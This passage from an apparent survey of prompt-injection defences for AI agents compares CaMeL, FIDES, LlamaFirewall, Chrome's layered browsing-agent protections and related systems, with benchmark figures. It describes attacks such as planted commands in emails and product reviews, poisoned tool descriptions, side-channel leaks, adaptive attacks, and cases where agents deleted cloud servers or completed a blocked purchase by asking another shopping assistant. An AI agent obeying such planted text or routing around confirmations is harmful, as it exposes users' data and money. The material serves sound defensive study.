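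In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft later argued that the usual comparison is unfair to systems like FIDES. Benchmarks let the unprotected agent act without approval, then compare it with a protected agent that must stop whenever an action would violate a policy. But the researchers point out that many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, so they count the approvals an agent would need. On AgentDojo, a basic version of information-flow control cut that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the share of tasks completed.

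### When the user wants a document's instructions followed

In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the FIDES planner has read an untrusted file, the policy blocks the payment the user wanted. In an injection attack, an untrusted file also contains instructions to pay someone, but the user did not ask the agent to follow them. The file's source is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

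CaMeL has a similar difficulty because it writes its whole program before the agent reads anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the dual-LLM pattern to agents that operate a computer, and says the pattern can't solve tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deepest open problem for these defences is handling tasks that require acting on untrusted content.

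Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse a document. In their example, an email lists ten to-do items that each need a consequential action. The agent could read the email and ask for approval ten times, or the user could endorse the email once, and the system would then trust it and let the agent carry out all ten items. Their agent, Prudentia, also has access to the policies and plans around them. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and cut the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

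These counts come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would approve each action in a successful run, so the counts don't measure whether people would spot a malicious eleventh item in the email. Endorsement would give that item the same authority as the other ten. With separate approvals, the manager would at least see each action, but if she has to approve too many, she may stop reading them.

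### What else can get through

False information can still corrupt an answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The planner's steps remain correct, but the user gets nothing useful. The false account number for Hartley can also get through, because accounts is a permitted recipient and the policy may allow untrusted text in the body of the message. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes harm through text from its aims.

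Both systems also trust the user's request, and Costa and colleagues assume tool descriptions are trustworthy too. These designs therefore don't address the pasted instruction or the poisoned tool description in the earlier table of attacks.

Information can leak without passing through a variable. Suppose a private number sets how many times a program visits a web page. The page's owner could learn the number by counting the visits, even though the program never sent it. This kind of leak is a side channel. Narisetty and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper demonstrated two side-channel attacks against its own system, one using errors that an attacker could trigger. FIDES controls the direct flow of data but does not prevent leaks through the order in which the agent calls tools. Costa and colleagues considered a complete ban on such leaks too restrictive.

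Even a refusal can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, describes an agent that blocks an email because the email contains private notes. An attacker who sees the full blocked request may learn something about the notes, but seeing only which tool the agent tried to use is harmless.

Mistakes in policies and labels are probably a more common danger. Someone has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Labels can also be lost between systems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes one agent passing an injection from a database to another agent, whose privileged model reads it as an instruction. The proposed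 remedy is to keep the data's provenance when agents exchange messages. The month-end program in the SQL example failed to keep the provenance of stored names.

CaMeL's benefit can also disappear when the design is adapted to a different kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, tested a simplified version of CaMeL that controlled an agent's operating-system commands, along with another rule-based defence. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack success rate was not clearly different from the unprotected agent's. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, so the result does not show that the full CaMeL system fails.

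### Tests with adaptive attackers

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. Many classifiers and training methods also looked strong on fixed tests, until adaptive attackers tried twelve defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe therefore tested a defence outside the model against an attack designed for that defence.

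The researchers chose Progent, which is simpler than CaMeL or FIDES. In Progent, a language model writes rules about which tool calls a task needs and updates them as the agent works, and ordinary code enforces them. Progent does not track where values come from. The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a subset of AgentDojo, and repeated the test three times.

| Condition | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
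|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. It may have been weak, because the wording meant to mislead Progent's rule-writing model seems to have made the agent less likely to obey. The office tasks also provided little evidence, because no attack on them succeeded even without a defence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe bases its security tools on this kind of defence. Progent's developers had earlier reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks, so the two sets of results agree, but we can't infer from either how CaMeL or FIDES would do.

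*AutoDojo* (2026), another adaptive benchmark, covers Progent and a defence that checks where each argument of a tool call came from. For defences that rely on an extra language model, it treats its attack success rates as lower bounds, because attackers could do better by tuning their attacks to the exact model in use.

### Adding content checks

Tallam and Miller suggest several additions to CaMeL. They would screen the user's own request for harmful text, such as suspicious links and phrases that tell the model to ignore its instructions. They would also scan the agent's answers for misleading output by looking for hidden instructions, suspicious links and contradictions with the task. Neither check would be likely to catch Hartley's false account number.

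They tested neither addition against attacks. For the screening, they report only that it took less than 5 milliseconds in internal tests. For the answer check, they cite models that score over 90% on a general test of whether sentences contradict each other, which is a different task. They also say that simple filters block fewer than 30% of new attacks designed to make a model break its rules, and part of their own screening uses filters of this kind.

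They also propose to address side channels by limiting loops that depend on private data and handling errors uniformly. To address user fatigue, they would reserve the strictest approval for irreversible or external actions such as sending email. They give no test results for these changes to CaMeL either.

Costa and colleagues mention a different combination, in which an injection classifier checks an untrusted document and the system relabels it as trusted if it passes. This could let the agent follow instructions in the document that the user wants followed. But an attack would then only have to get past the classifier, because a document that passed it would also satisfy the policy. If the classifier missed 10% of malicious documents, the system would treat all of those as trusted. Costa and colleagues did not test the idea, and they warn that relying on such detectors could dilute the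 system's guarantees.

Wang and colleagues tested a combination of provenance and intent. Their system, AuthGraph, uses one model to record what the agent did and another to work out what the user authorised. The second model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so an injection in a tool's output can't influence its initial plan. AuthGraph then compares the two models' outputs. Suppose a user asks the agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a malicious hotel listing includes a flight code. The user authorised a flight booking, but the plan requires the code to come from the flight search. AuthGraph blocks the booking because the code isn't in those search results.

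AuthGraph addresses two weaknesses of CaMeL. It doesn't require anyone to write a policy for each task, and it lets the plan expand, within limits, after the agent reads new information. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks, compared with 79% without a defence. On AgentDyn, AuthGraph completed 51% of tasks and let 2% of attacks succeed, while CaMeL completed no tasks.

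Wang and colleagues also removed one check at a time. Without the intent check, in which a model judges whether an unexpected tool call fits the task, 21% of attacks succeeded. Without the check on the source of each value, 18% did. Each rate is about half the rate without any defence. If the two checks had failed independently, by a rough estimate at least 9% of attacks would have got past the complete system, but only 1% did. The checks seem to have caught largely different attacks, as in the Littlewood and Miller model, where each layer has its own hard inputs.

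That is good evidence for combining the two kinds of defence against these benchmark attacks. An adaptive attacker might find more ways past both, particularly because AuthGraph uses language models for the intent check and some of its source checks. Wang and colleagues exclude cases where the user tells the agent to do whatever an email says, and acknowledge that AuthGraph can't detect a false value from the correct source.

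*APEX* combines similar information differently. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the system turns the user's request into a contract listing the allowed actions and how the agent may obtain their details. It then allows an action only if the contract and the record of tool results support it. It also plants decoy values that a legitimate action would never use, so if one appears in a proposed action, the agent has used unauthorised information. In *APEX*'s own tests, no attacks succeeded on five of six benchmarks, 0.56% succeeded on the sixth, and three adaptive attacks also failed. The system still can't stop harm that the user's request permits. For example, if the manager asks for a reply based on an email thread whose content an attacker controls, the reply may pass every check and still be false.

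## LlamaFirewall: detecting injected text and checking the agent's intent

CaMeL and FIDES record where each value came from, and developers have to build the agent around that record. LlamaFirewall, which Meta released as open-source software in 2025, keeps no such record and adds content-based checks to an existing agent. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks for prompt injection. PromptGuard 2, an injection classifier, scores incoming text, and AlignmentCheck, an intent check, compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request. A third component, CodeShield, looks for security flaws in code that agents write.

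### Scoring incoming text

PromptGuard 2 is a small language model, with 86 million parameters in its larger version. It gives a passage of text a score between 0 and 1, with a high score meaning the passage is probably malicious. In examples from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit command to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The developer sets a threshold, and the system blocks any passage that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but blocks more harmless text.

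On a private English test, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. Meta credits most of the gain to a change in training that made the scores more reliable on unfamiliar text.

PromptGuard 2 also has a narrower task than the first version, which was designed to detect any text that might divert an agent from its goal. The first version raised too many false alarms because it had no access to the user's request. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the current version labels text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. A polite email asking the office manager's assistant to forward some contracts is therefore outside its scope. PromptGuard 2 can also process at most 512 tokens at a time, so the developer has to split a long email and scan each piece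 separately.

### Comparing actions with the request

AlignmentCheck uses a much larger general-purpose model, which in the main test was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. After each step the agent takes, the model receives:

- the user's original request
- the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, shortened if necessary
- the agent's latest action and its reasoning for that action

The model then judges whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Its instructions are to treat an action as a departure from the user's goal only if the action is clearly unrelated to the request and has some effect, and to let doubtful cases pass.

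In one test run, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. AlignmentCheck let the agent open the first site but flagged the action when the agent opened a site the user hadn't mentioned. These two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, while PromptGuard 2 needs about 0.09 seconds for a full 512-token passage.

The agent's reasoning is useful evidence because agents often state why they are doing something, such as transferring money because a website told them to. On Meta's own set of 300 attacked and 300 harmless scenarios, AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick caught over 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless runs. Smaller models raised many more false alarms.

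### What each check can miss

PromptGuard 2 can stop an email before the agent reads it, which matters if the email contains an override that would make the agent write a misleading summary. AlignmentCheck would probably let that summary through, because the manager asked for a summary.

AlignmentCheck can catch the polite request for contracts, because forwarding them has nothing to do with the Hartley invoice. It could also flag the extra recipient that a poisoned tool description adds to outgoing mail. But if the manager pastes a harmful instruction into her own message, AlignmentCheck treats it as part of her goal. PromptGuard 2 can scan her message too, but it would flag the instruction only if it were worded as an explicit override.

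Neither check would catch Hartley's false account number. Both could also miss an injection that avoids override language and asks for something related to the user's task. The staff restructuring email that OpenAI reproduces may be an example. The user had asked for research on emails about a new employee process, and the attacker presented disclosing an employee's details as a step in that process.

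### Results for each check and for both

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two checks on stored records of ten language models running AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for CaMeL. Each model had done the tasks once without an attack and once with the same standard attack. PromptGuard 2 read the user's messages and the tool outputs, while AlignmentCheck read only the agent's messages. If either check flagged a record, the researchers counted the attack as stopped, or the task as failed if there was no attack.

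| Defence | Attack success rate | Share of successful attacks that remained | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 100% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 16.4% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 9.9% | 42.7% |

The third column makes it possible to test for independent failure:

```
expected if misses are independent = 0.427 × 0.164 = 0.070
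measured with both checks          = 0.0175 / 0.1763 = 0.099
```

If PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck had missed attacks independently, 7.0% of the attacks that succeeded without them would still have succeeded, for an attack success rate of 1.23%. The actual share was 9.9%. AlignmentCheck missed 16% of these attacks overall, but 23% of those that PromptGuard 2 missed. The joint-miss formula from the section on redundant software gives a φ of about 0.16, a weak positive correlation between their misses.

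The combination was still clearly better than either check alone. Adding PromptGuard 2 stopped about two-fifths of the attacks that still succeeded with AlignmentCheck alone, and reduced the share of tasks completed by less than half a percentage point. So two content-based defences can complement each other, at least when one examines the incoming text and the other the agent's behaviour.

False alarms from AlignmentCheck alone reduced the share of tasks completed by 4.6 percentage points, and those from the other check alone reduced it by 0.7. Using both checks reduced it by 5.1 points, which is close to the sum of the separate losses, as one would expect. That is about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed.

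These results depend on the chosen threshold. According to Meta's model card, PromptGuard 2 prevented 81.2% of AgentDojo attacks at a threshold that reduced task completion by 3%. In the combined test, it prevented 57% of attacks and reduced task completion by 1.5%.

A more serious limitation is that the records contained only one kind of attack, in which the attacker presents the planted text as important instructions. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that PromptGuard 2 may not be enough against more varied attacks. The correlation of 0.16 could also be very different for attacks worded differently. Because the researchers replayed old records, no attacker could respond to a block and try again. They also counted an attack as stopped if a check flagged the record at any point, even after the harmful action.

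The paper claims that the combination gives much stronger protection than CaMeL. That is hard to reconcile with CaMeL's own results, in which no attack within its threat model succeeded.

### The case for content checks

Content checks are much easier to adopt than a design such as CaMeL. A developer can add them to an existing assistant without writing a policy for each tool or labelling every piece of data. The replay test, for example, applied both checks to ten models' runs without changing any of the agents. CaMeL also has difficulty with tasks where the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document. An assistant with content checks can still do these tasks, provided that the check recognises the actions as part of the user's request.

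They can also examine text from channels that an identity-based rule trusts, such as a poisoned tool description or an email from a colleague's hijacked account.

An intent check can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. If the assistant misunderstands the manager and starts to delete her invoices, it breaks no rule about sources, but the action still conflicts with her request. This is probably the strongest reason to use an intent check alongside an identity-based defence. An organisation can't list every harmful action in advance, and a general-purpose model may recognise one that nobody wrote a rule for.

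### Willison's objection to filters

Willison, who proposed the dual-LLM pattern, has opposed this approach since prompt injection got its name. His *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) rejects proposals to have one model check the input or output of another. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) criticises vendors who claim their filters catch "95% of attacks", because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Willison later said the same of 99%, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through.

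Willison objects that an average over past attacks is a poor guide to how a filter will perform against someone who can choose the next attack and keep trying. Once the attacker finds wording that works, the same text may work against every user of the filter. By this standard LlamaFirewall also fails, because one in ten of the attacks that succeeded without it in its test still got past both checks. Willison would instead remove one of the three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out.

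A filter can still make an attack harder by stopping people who copy known attacks and making other attackers spend time developing new ones. Meta recommends PromptGuard 2 for monitoring as well as blocking, because repeated alerts can show who is misusing a system and how. If the manager's company saw several blocked emails from the same source, it could investigate before one got through.

This reply is weaker for a filter that anyone can download, because attackers can test their wording on their own copy of PromptGuard 2 and send the company only a version that passes. Testing against AlignmentCheck would be harder, because its verdict depends on how a particular agent behaves with a particular request.

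The reply also doesn't fully answer Willison's objection. A filter that stops most attempts is worth having if a successful attack does limited damage, for instance because the assistant can't send files outside the company, but a lower success rate is not enough if one successful attack could expose every customer's records.

### How detectors do against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including PromptGuard but not AlignmentCheck, against attackers who adapted to them. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although earlier evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers also got past combinations of detectors, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks as part of a broader defence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026)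 cites another study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences.

Newer work tries to make the decision depend less on how the attacker's text is worded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) proposes RETA, which trains an agent to reason about whether each action follows from the user's task, since that task stays the same however an attacker rewords the injection. A second model wrote the injections for the training examples and was rewarded for variety as well as success. Without the reward for variety, it could have kept repeating one successful attack, and the agent would have learned to resist only that attack.

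RETA kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. The averages were 2.92% and 3.75% on two small models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tests ran each of the six attacks on 40 cases per model, so these averages correspond to seven and nine successes in 240 trials. The results are encouraging, but the sample is small and the models are far less capable than those in commercial agents.

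He and colleagues also retested seven earlier defences, including PromptGuard, on the 4-billion-parameter model. The most successful attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of this increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

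The largest recent test of detectors uses injections from real websites. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 web pages with injections, most of them from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They paired each page with a copy without the injection, so that a detector couldn't score well just by recognising the topic or layout. They trained a small detector on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

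| Detector | Pages classified correctly | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, the new detector | 93–98% | 1–7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91% | 14–15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86–88% | 4–5% |

The ranges cover three text formats in which an agent might receive a page. Since half the test pages contained injections, the figures imply that the new detector missed about 2–8% of attacks and Claude Opus 5.5 missed more than 20%. The miss rates are probably higher for new attacks. The researchers found candidate pages with an existing classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, then kept only those that a panel of language models judged to contain an injection, so the test excluded attacks that none of these tools recognised.

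The new detector's scores come from tests with fixed injections. To see how much adaptation could matter, the researchers also let an automated attacker revise injections up to 64 times against seven agents running without the detector. The original injections achieved the attacker's goal on 0.5–4% of tasks. After revision, the rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for the other five. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often than those that only had to change the agent's answer (8% compared with 41% for Claude Sonnet 5).

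The meaning of an adaptive test result also depends on what the attacker could see. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* includes adaptive attacks in its test of detectors that read a model's internal signals, but its attacker revised the text using only the target model's behaviour and never saw the detector's scores. The test therefore shows whether a detector can recognise attacks that work better on the model, but not whether it can withstand an attacker trying to evade it.

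### Attacks on the intent check itself

The same kind of text that misleads the agent can also mislead an intent check that uses a language model. If the check reads the stranger's email to judge the agent's action, the email can include a false reason for approving that action.

Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge this risk and try to reduce it by withholding tool outputs from AlignmentCheck. They also suggest using PromptGuard 2 to scan the text it does read. But the attacker's claims can still reach AlignmentCheck through the agent's reasoning. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to buy party supplies, and an injection in the search results claims that the user now wants to see a list of apartments. The agent then writes that the user has changed the request. All six versions of AlignmentCheck flagged the next action, although the one with the smallest model gave an unrelated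 reason. The injection was easy to spot because apartments have nothing to do with party supplies. If an attacker gave a plausible reason why an action served the original request, the agent might repeat that reason, and AlignmentCheck could not compare it with the tool output it came from.

A separate check can help even if it uses the same model as the agent. In *BrowseSafe++*, 15 models each did a task on a page with an injection and, separately, judged whether the page contained one. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, it had flagged the page in the separate check. A model doing a task may therefore follow an injection that it would flag in a dedicated check. In the other 26%, the model followed the injection and also failed to flag it, even though no attacker had tried to fool both the agent and the check.

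Designers can also keep the attacker's text away from the check altogether. AuthGraph works out what the user authorised before it reads any tool output, and Google shields the intent check in Chrome's browsing agent from web text. But the check then has less information. It can confirm that the manager asked for Hartley's bank details to be sent to accounts, as the assistant is about to do, but without the email it can't establish where the account number came from.

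## Chrome's browsing agent: limiting sites and vetting actions

Chrome includes an agent, built on Google's Gemini models, that can click, type and move between websites in the user's own browser. The user may be logged in to email, a bank and several shops in that browser, so an injection on one site could make the agent misuse another. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google limits the sites the agent can use and checks what it does on them.

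### The layers

Browsers already separate websites by origin, the combination of protocol (such as https), host name and port in a page's address. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin can't read another's data, so a shop's script can't read the office manager's webmail. But an agent can read her webmail and type what it read into the shop's page.

Chrome limits which sites the agent can use by keeping two lists of origins for each task, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent can read content from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. It can pass data only to the read-writable origins. Chrome does not show the model content from any other origin, including adverts and other frames embedded in a permitted page. When the planner (the model that chooses each step) proposes a new site, a gating function checks whether the site is relevant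 to the task. This function receives no untrusted web content.

The User Alignment Critic is a separate Gemini model that checks each action the planner proposes against the user's intent before Chrome carries it out. The critic receives metadata about the action, without the unfiltered text of the page, and approves or rejects the action. The planner tries again after a rejection and can return control to the user after repeated failures. Parker names the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations.

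An injection classifier also scans every page the agent reads. It runs in parallel with the planner, and Chrome takes no action based on content that the classifier flags.

Finally, the agent needs the user's permission to open any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking sites, and to sign in with a saved password. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, and either ask permission or let the user complete the step.

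| Layer | What it decides by | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | Code enforces the lists; the gating function judges which sites suit the task | Mixed |
| User Alignment Critic | Whether the action serves the request | Content-based, behind an identity-based rule on what it may read |
| Page classifier | What the page says | Content-based |
| Confirmation for listed sites | Which site the agent is about to open | Closest to identity-based |
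| Confirmation for purchases and messages | What the action would do | Content-based |

The list of sensitive sites doesn't quite fit either definition, because it concerns where the agent is going rather than where a text came from. But like an identity-based rule, it gives the same result however an attacker words the page.

### A command in a product review

The office manager asks the agent to find the best-reviewed desk lamp under £40 on a shop's website and put it in her basket. One review contains a command to open her webmail and send the latest invoice to an outside address. The origin sets do not block this review, because it is part of the shop's own page. If the same command had been in an advert from an unrelated origin, they would have hidden it from the agent.

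1. The classifier scans the page. If it recognises the command, Chrome blocks any action based on it. If it misses the command, the outcome depends on the planner.
2. The planner reads the review. Google has trained Gemini on known attacks and uses spotlighting to mark web text, so the planner may ignore the command. If it obeys, it proposes opening the webmail site.
3. The gating function compares that site with the request for a lamp and should refuse it. If it admits the site, the agent can read the manager's messages and start to write one.
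4. The critic checks each of these actions, and should reject them because she did not ask for an email. If it approves them, only the confirmation is left.
5. Chrome should ask her before it sends the message. If it fails to recognise the click as sending a message, or if she approves without reading, the attacker gets the invoice.

These layers are not fully independent. The check on new sites uses a variant of the critic, so a vague request could weaken both. If the manager had asked the agent to "sort out the lamp order", her webmail might have seemed relevant, since shops send order confirmations there, and sending an email might have seemed relevant too.

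Now suppose the command tells the agent to choose a particular £39 lamp that most customers disliked. The agent never leaves the shop, so the origin sets make no difference. The critic can confirm that the agent is adding a lamp under £40 to the basket, as the manager asked. The manager may be able to object before she pays, but she can't see from the basket that the agent chose the lamp because of a planted command. Only the classifier and the planner's own resistance are likely to stop this attack. If the attacker posts false praise instead, there is no command for the classifier to flag, as with Hartley's false account number.

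### Why the critic does not read the page

Chrome's critic reads less than LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, which reads the agent's reasoning, where an attacker's claims may appear. The critic is a content-based defence, but it is trustworthy only as long as an identity-based rule keeps out all text from web pages, regardless of its content. If the metadata included wording that the page's author controls, such as a button's label, an attacker could put text directly into the critic's input.

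The separation should also make the planner and the critic less likely to fail together, because wording that misleads the planner does not reach the critic. Parker claims that the web cannot poison the critic "directly", but an indirect route remains because the planner has read the page and chooses the action that the critic examines. If that action includes text for the agent to type, some of it could come from the review. How much this matters depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker does not describe in detail.

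The drawback is that the critic has less context. It can't read the reviews, so it can't tell whether the lamp in the basket has the best ones. It also can't easily judge tasks whose steps appear only on a web page. Suppose the manager asks the agent to return the lamp by following the shop's instructions, which require emailing a photograph to a repair firm. The critic can't see those instructions, so it has to decide from her request alone whether an email to an unfamiliar company is legitimate. If it approves the email, it might also approve one to an attacker. If it refuses, the agent can't finish the task. Parker argues that the critic has a simpler job than the planner because it only has to approve or reject. This argument is convincing for the stolen invoice but less so for the repair firm.

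### What is unproven

Google's security team runs automated tests in which malicious sites try to derail the agent, and uses the attack success rates to guide changes. Google's post does not give those rates, so outsiders can't use them to judge the design. The first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the read-writable origins, so it limited where the agent could act but not which origins it could read. Berschadski (2026) restates the design for business customers in *Future Mode Part 2* and writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but he adds no test results and does not say whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set.

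Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking these defences. According to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025), qualifying attacks include those that make the agent act without confirmation or that take sensitive data without giving the user an effective chance to approve. Both kinds of attack bypass the user's approval, so Google evidently relies on that approval as an important defence. User fatigue could weaken it, as with CaMeL and FIDES.

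Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsing products at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that they got Gemini in Chrome to delete servers rented from Amazon's cloud service. The layers in use therefore failed to prevent at least one consequential action. The demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed or which layer failed.

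The reporter still considered Chrome the best of the five. The researchers could not get it to tamper with local files, struggled to get it to open a malicious address, and found that only Google had fixed every flaw they reported. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, however, says the researchers in the same study judged OpenAI's Atlas browser the best protected. Neither ranking means much without success rates for each product.

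In one of the Atlas results, OpenAI's safety measures stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant to complete it, and the assistant did. A confirmation that appears when an agent presses "buy" may not appear when the agent sends a chat message with the same effect.

### Applying the same-origin policy to agents

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far origin-based limits protect browsing agents. They tested Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and three open-source agents, but not Chrome. In each run, an agent first handled private information on one site, then did an ordinary task on a second site where an attacker had planted a command to disclose that information. Atlas disclosed it in 99 of 150 runs.

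Agents can also leak data without an attacker. The researchers put a page containing private information in a frame on another site and asked the agent to summarise the whole page in a text box on that site. The open-source agent BrowserOS copied private information into the box every time. Chrome's read-only set, the part the first version lacked, is meant to prevent this by hiding frames from unrelated origins.

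The proposed remedy, SOPGuard, labels data with the origin it came from. If the agent tries to write the data to a different origin, SOPGuard asks the user first. In the paper's own benchmark, it reduced the rate of unauthorised transfers to zero, added 2–6% to running time, and made no significant difference to how many tasks the agent completed. However, the labels depend partly on the agent's own language model, which SOPGuard uses to identify which earlier data went into a new piece of text. The better models did this accurately in tests without attacks.

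Wang and colleagues also tried five injection detectors on the contaminated pages, and none had both a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate. One missed at most 1% of attacks but flagged 6–44% of clean pages, depending on the type of site. Another missed 41–64% of attacks. They did not test Google's classifier, but these results are a reason not to expect much from it alone.

### Attacks within one site

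SOPGuard does not act when data stays on the same site. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a private message on a social network that tells an agent to copy the user's recovery email address into her public profile. Both pages have the same origin, so SOPGuard did not ask for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. Yet it interrupted all 25 runs of a harmless task because the agent had to copy a product's name from one site to another.

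Chrome's origin sets would also allow the agent to change the profile if the social network were on the writable list. Chrome's critic might still reject the change because the user hadn't requested it. An intent check can therefore catch unrequested actions that a rule about sites allows, provided the metadata shows what the agent is about to publish.

SPIDES replaces the single label for a site with labels for each part of a page. The site's owner marks whether each part is trustworthy and who may read it. A shop would mark its prices as trusted, its customers' reviews as untrusted, and the manager's saved card as readable only by her and the shop. As in FIDES, variables hide the untrusted and private parts from the planner. If the planner opens an untrusted variable, the user must approve its later clicks on trusted sites.

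Zverev and colleagues compared the two systems on 28 artificial websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that the planner would obey any planted command that reached it, so in those cases they replaced its response with the actions the attacker wanted. The ranges below cover five models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average approvals per completed task |
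|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% | – |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% | 0.22 |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% | 1.84 |

The zero result tests the rules, not any model's resistance to persuasion. It also depends on the experiment's assumptions that the labels are correct and that the user rejects every malicious request. Most websites would first have to add the labels. In the lamp example, SPIDES would probably ask the manager to approve the choice even without an attack, because the agent must rely on untrusted reviews to choose the best-reviewed lamp.

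### Who wrote each part of the page

An origin can also misidentify the source of text on a page. Many online shops load scripts from other companies, for features such as adverts and chat windows. If such a script writes text into the shop's page, the browser gives that text the shop's origin. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that Chrome's agent hides unrelated frames but would treat this text as the shop's own.

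Iqbal measured the problem on 1,270 real web pages by recording which script created or changed each element, such as a heading, link or text field. With this method he attributed an average of 22.7% of a page's elements to third parties, compared with 10% using ordinary browser records. Those records missed at least one third-party element on 86% of the pages.

His system, INTACT, uses this fuller record and changes how the agent reads a page. The planner receives one element at a time, along with the user's request and a list of earlier steps that contains no text from other elements. It can act only on the element it has just read, so a review that tells the agent to open a link has no effect, because the review is not a link. Ordinary code checks that each action is possible for its element, and asks the user before the agent acts on anything from a third party.

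To test this, Iqbal put attacks into 1,091 of the pages and instructed the model to follow any planted command. A planner that read whole pages followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led to a proposed action, and each would have reached the user as a request for consent. Most of these proposals came from attacks that asked the agent to use the attacker's button or text field. INTACT never copied another party's data into those fields.

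Because of this isolation, INTACT's planner can't compare values in different elements, so in the lamp task it could not identify the lamp with the best reviews. It also made an average of 55 model calls per task, compared with one for the ordinary planner. A language model acting as judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary planner's.

INTACT also trusts whatever the site itself delivers, which seems to include reviews stored on the shop's own server. Its planner would still keep a review from directing clicks elsewhere, but a link inside the review would not count as third-party, so the agent could follow it without asking. Sites that offer tools to agents raise the same problem. Montti (2026), in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, reports that Chrome's guidance on WebMCP, which lets websites provide such tools, warns that attackers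 can manipulate agents through tools the agents are built to trust.

### Gemini's layers outside Chrome

Google has since described similar defences for Gemini's agent, which browses, runs code and works with a user's files. By default, this agent runs on an isolated virtual machine in Google's cloud, not in the user's browser. When it reaches a login page, it gives the user control of the cloud browser so she can sign in herself.

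Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that classifiers scan web pages, emails and files before the planner receives them. In Chrome, however, the classifier runs alongside the planner, which saves time but lets the planner read any injection. Gemini's model also has its own checks for injected instructions.

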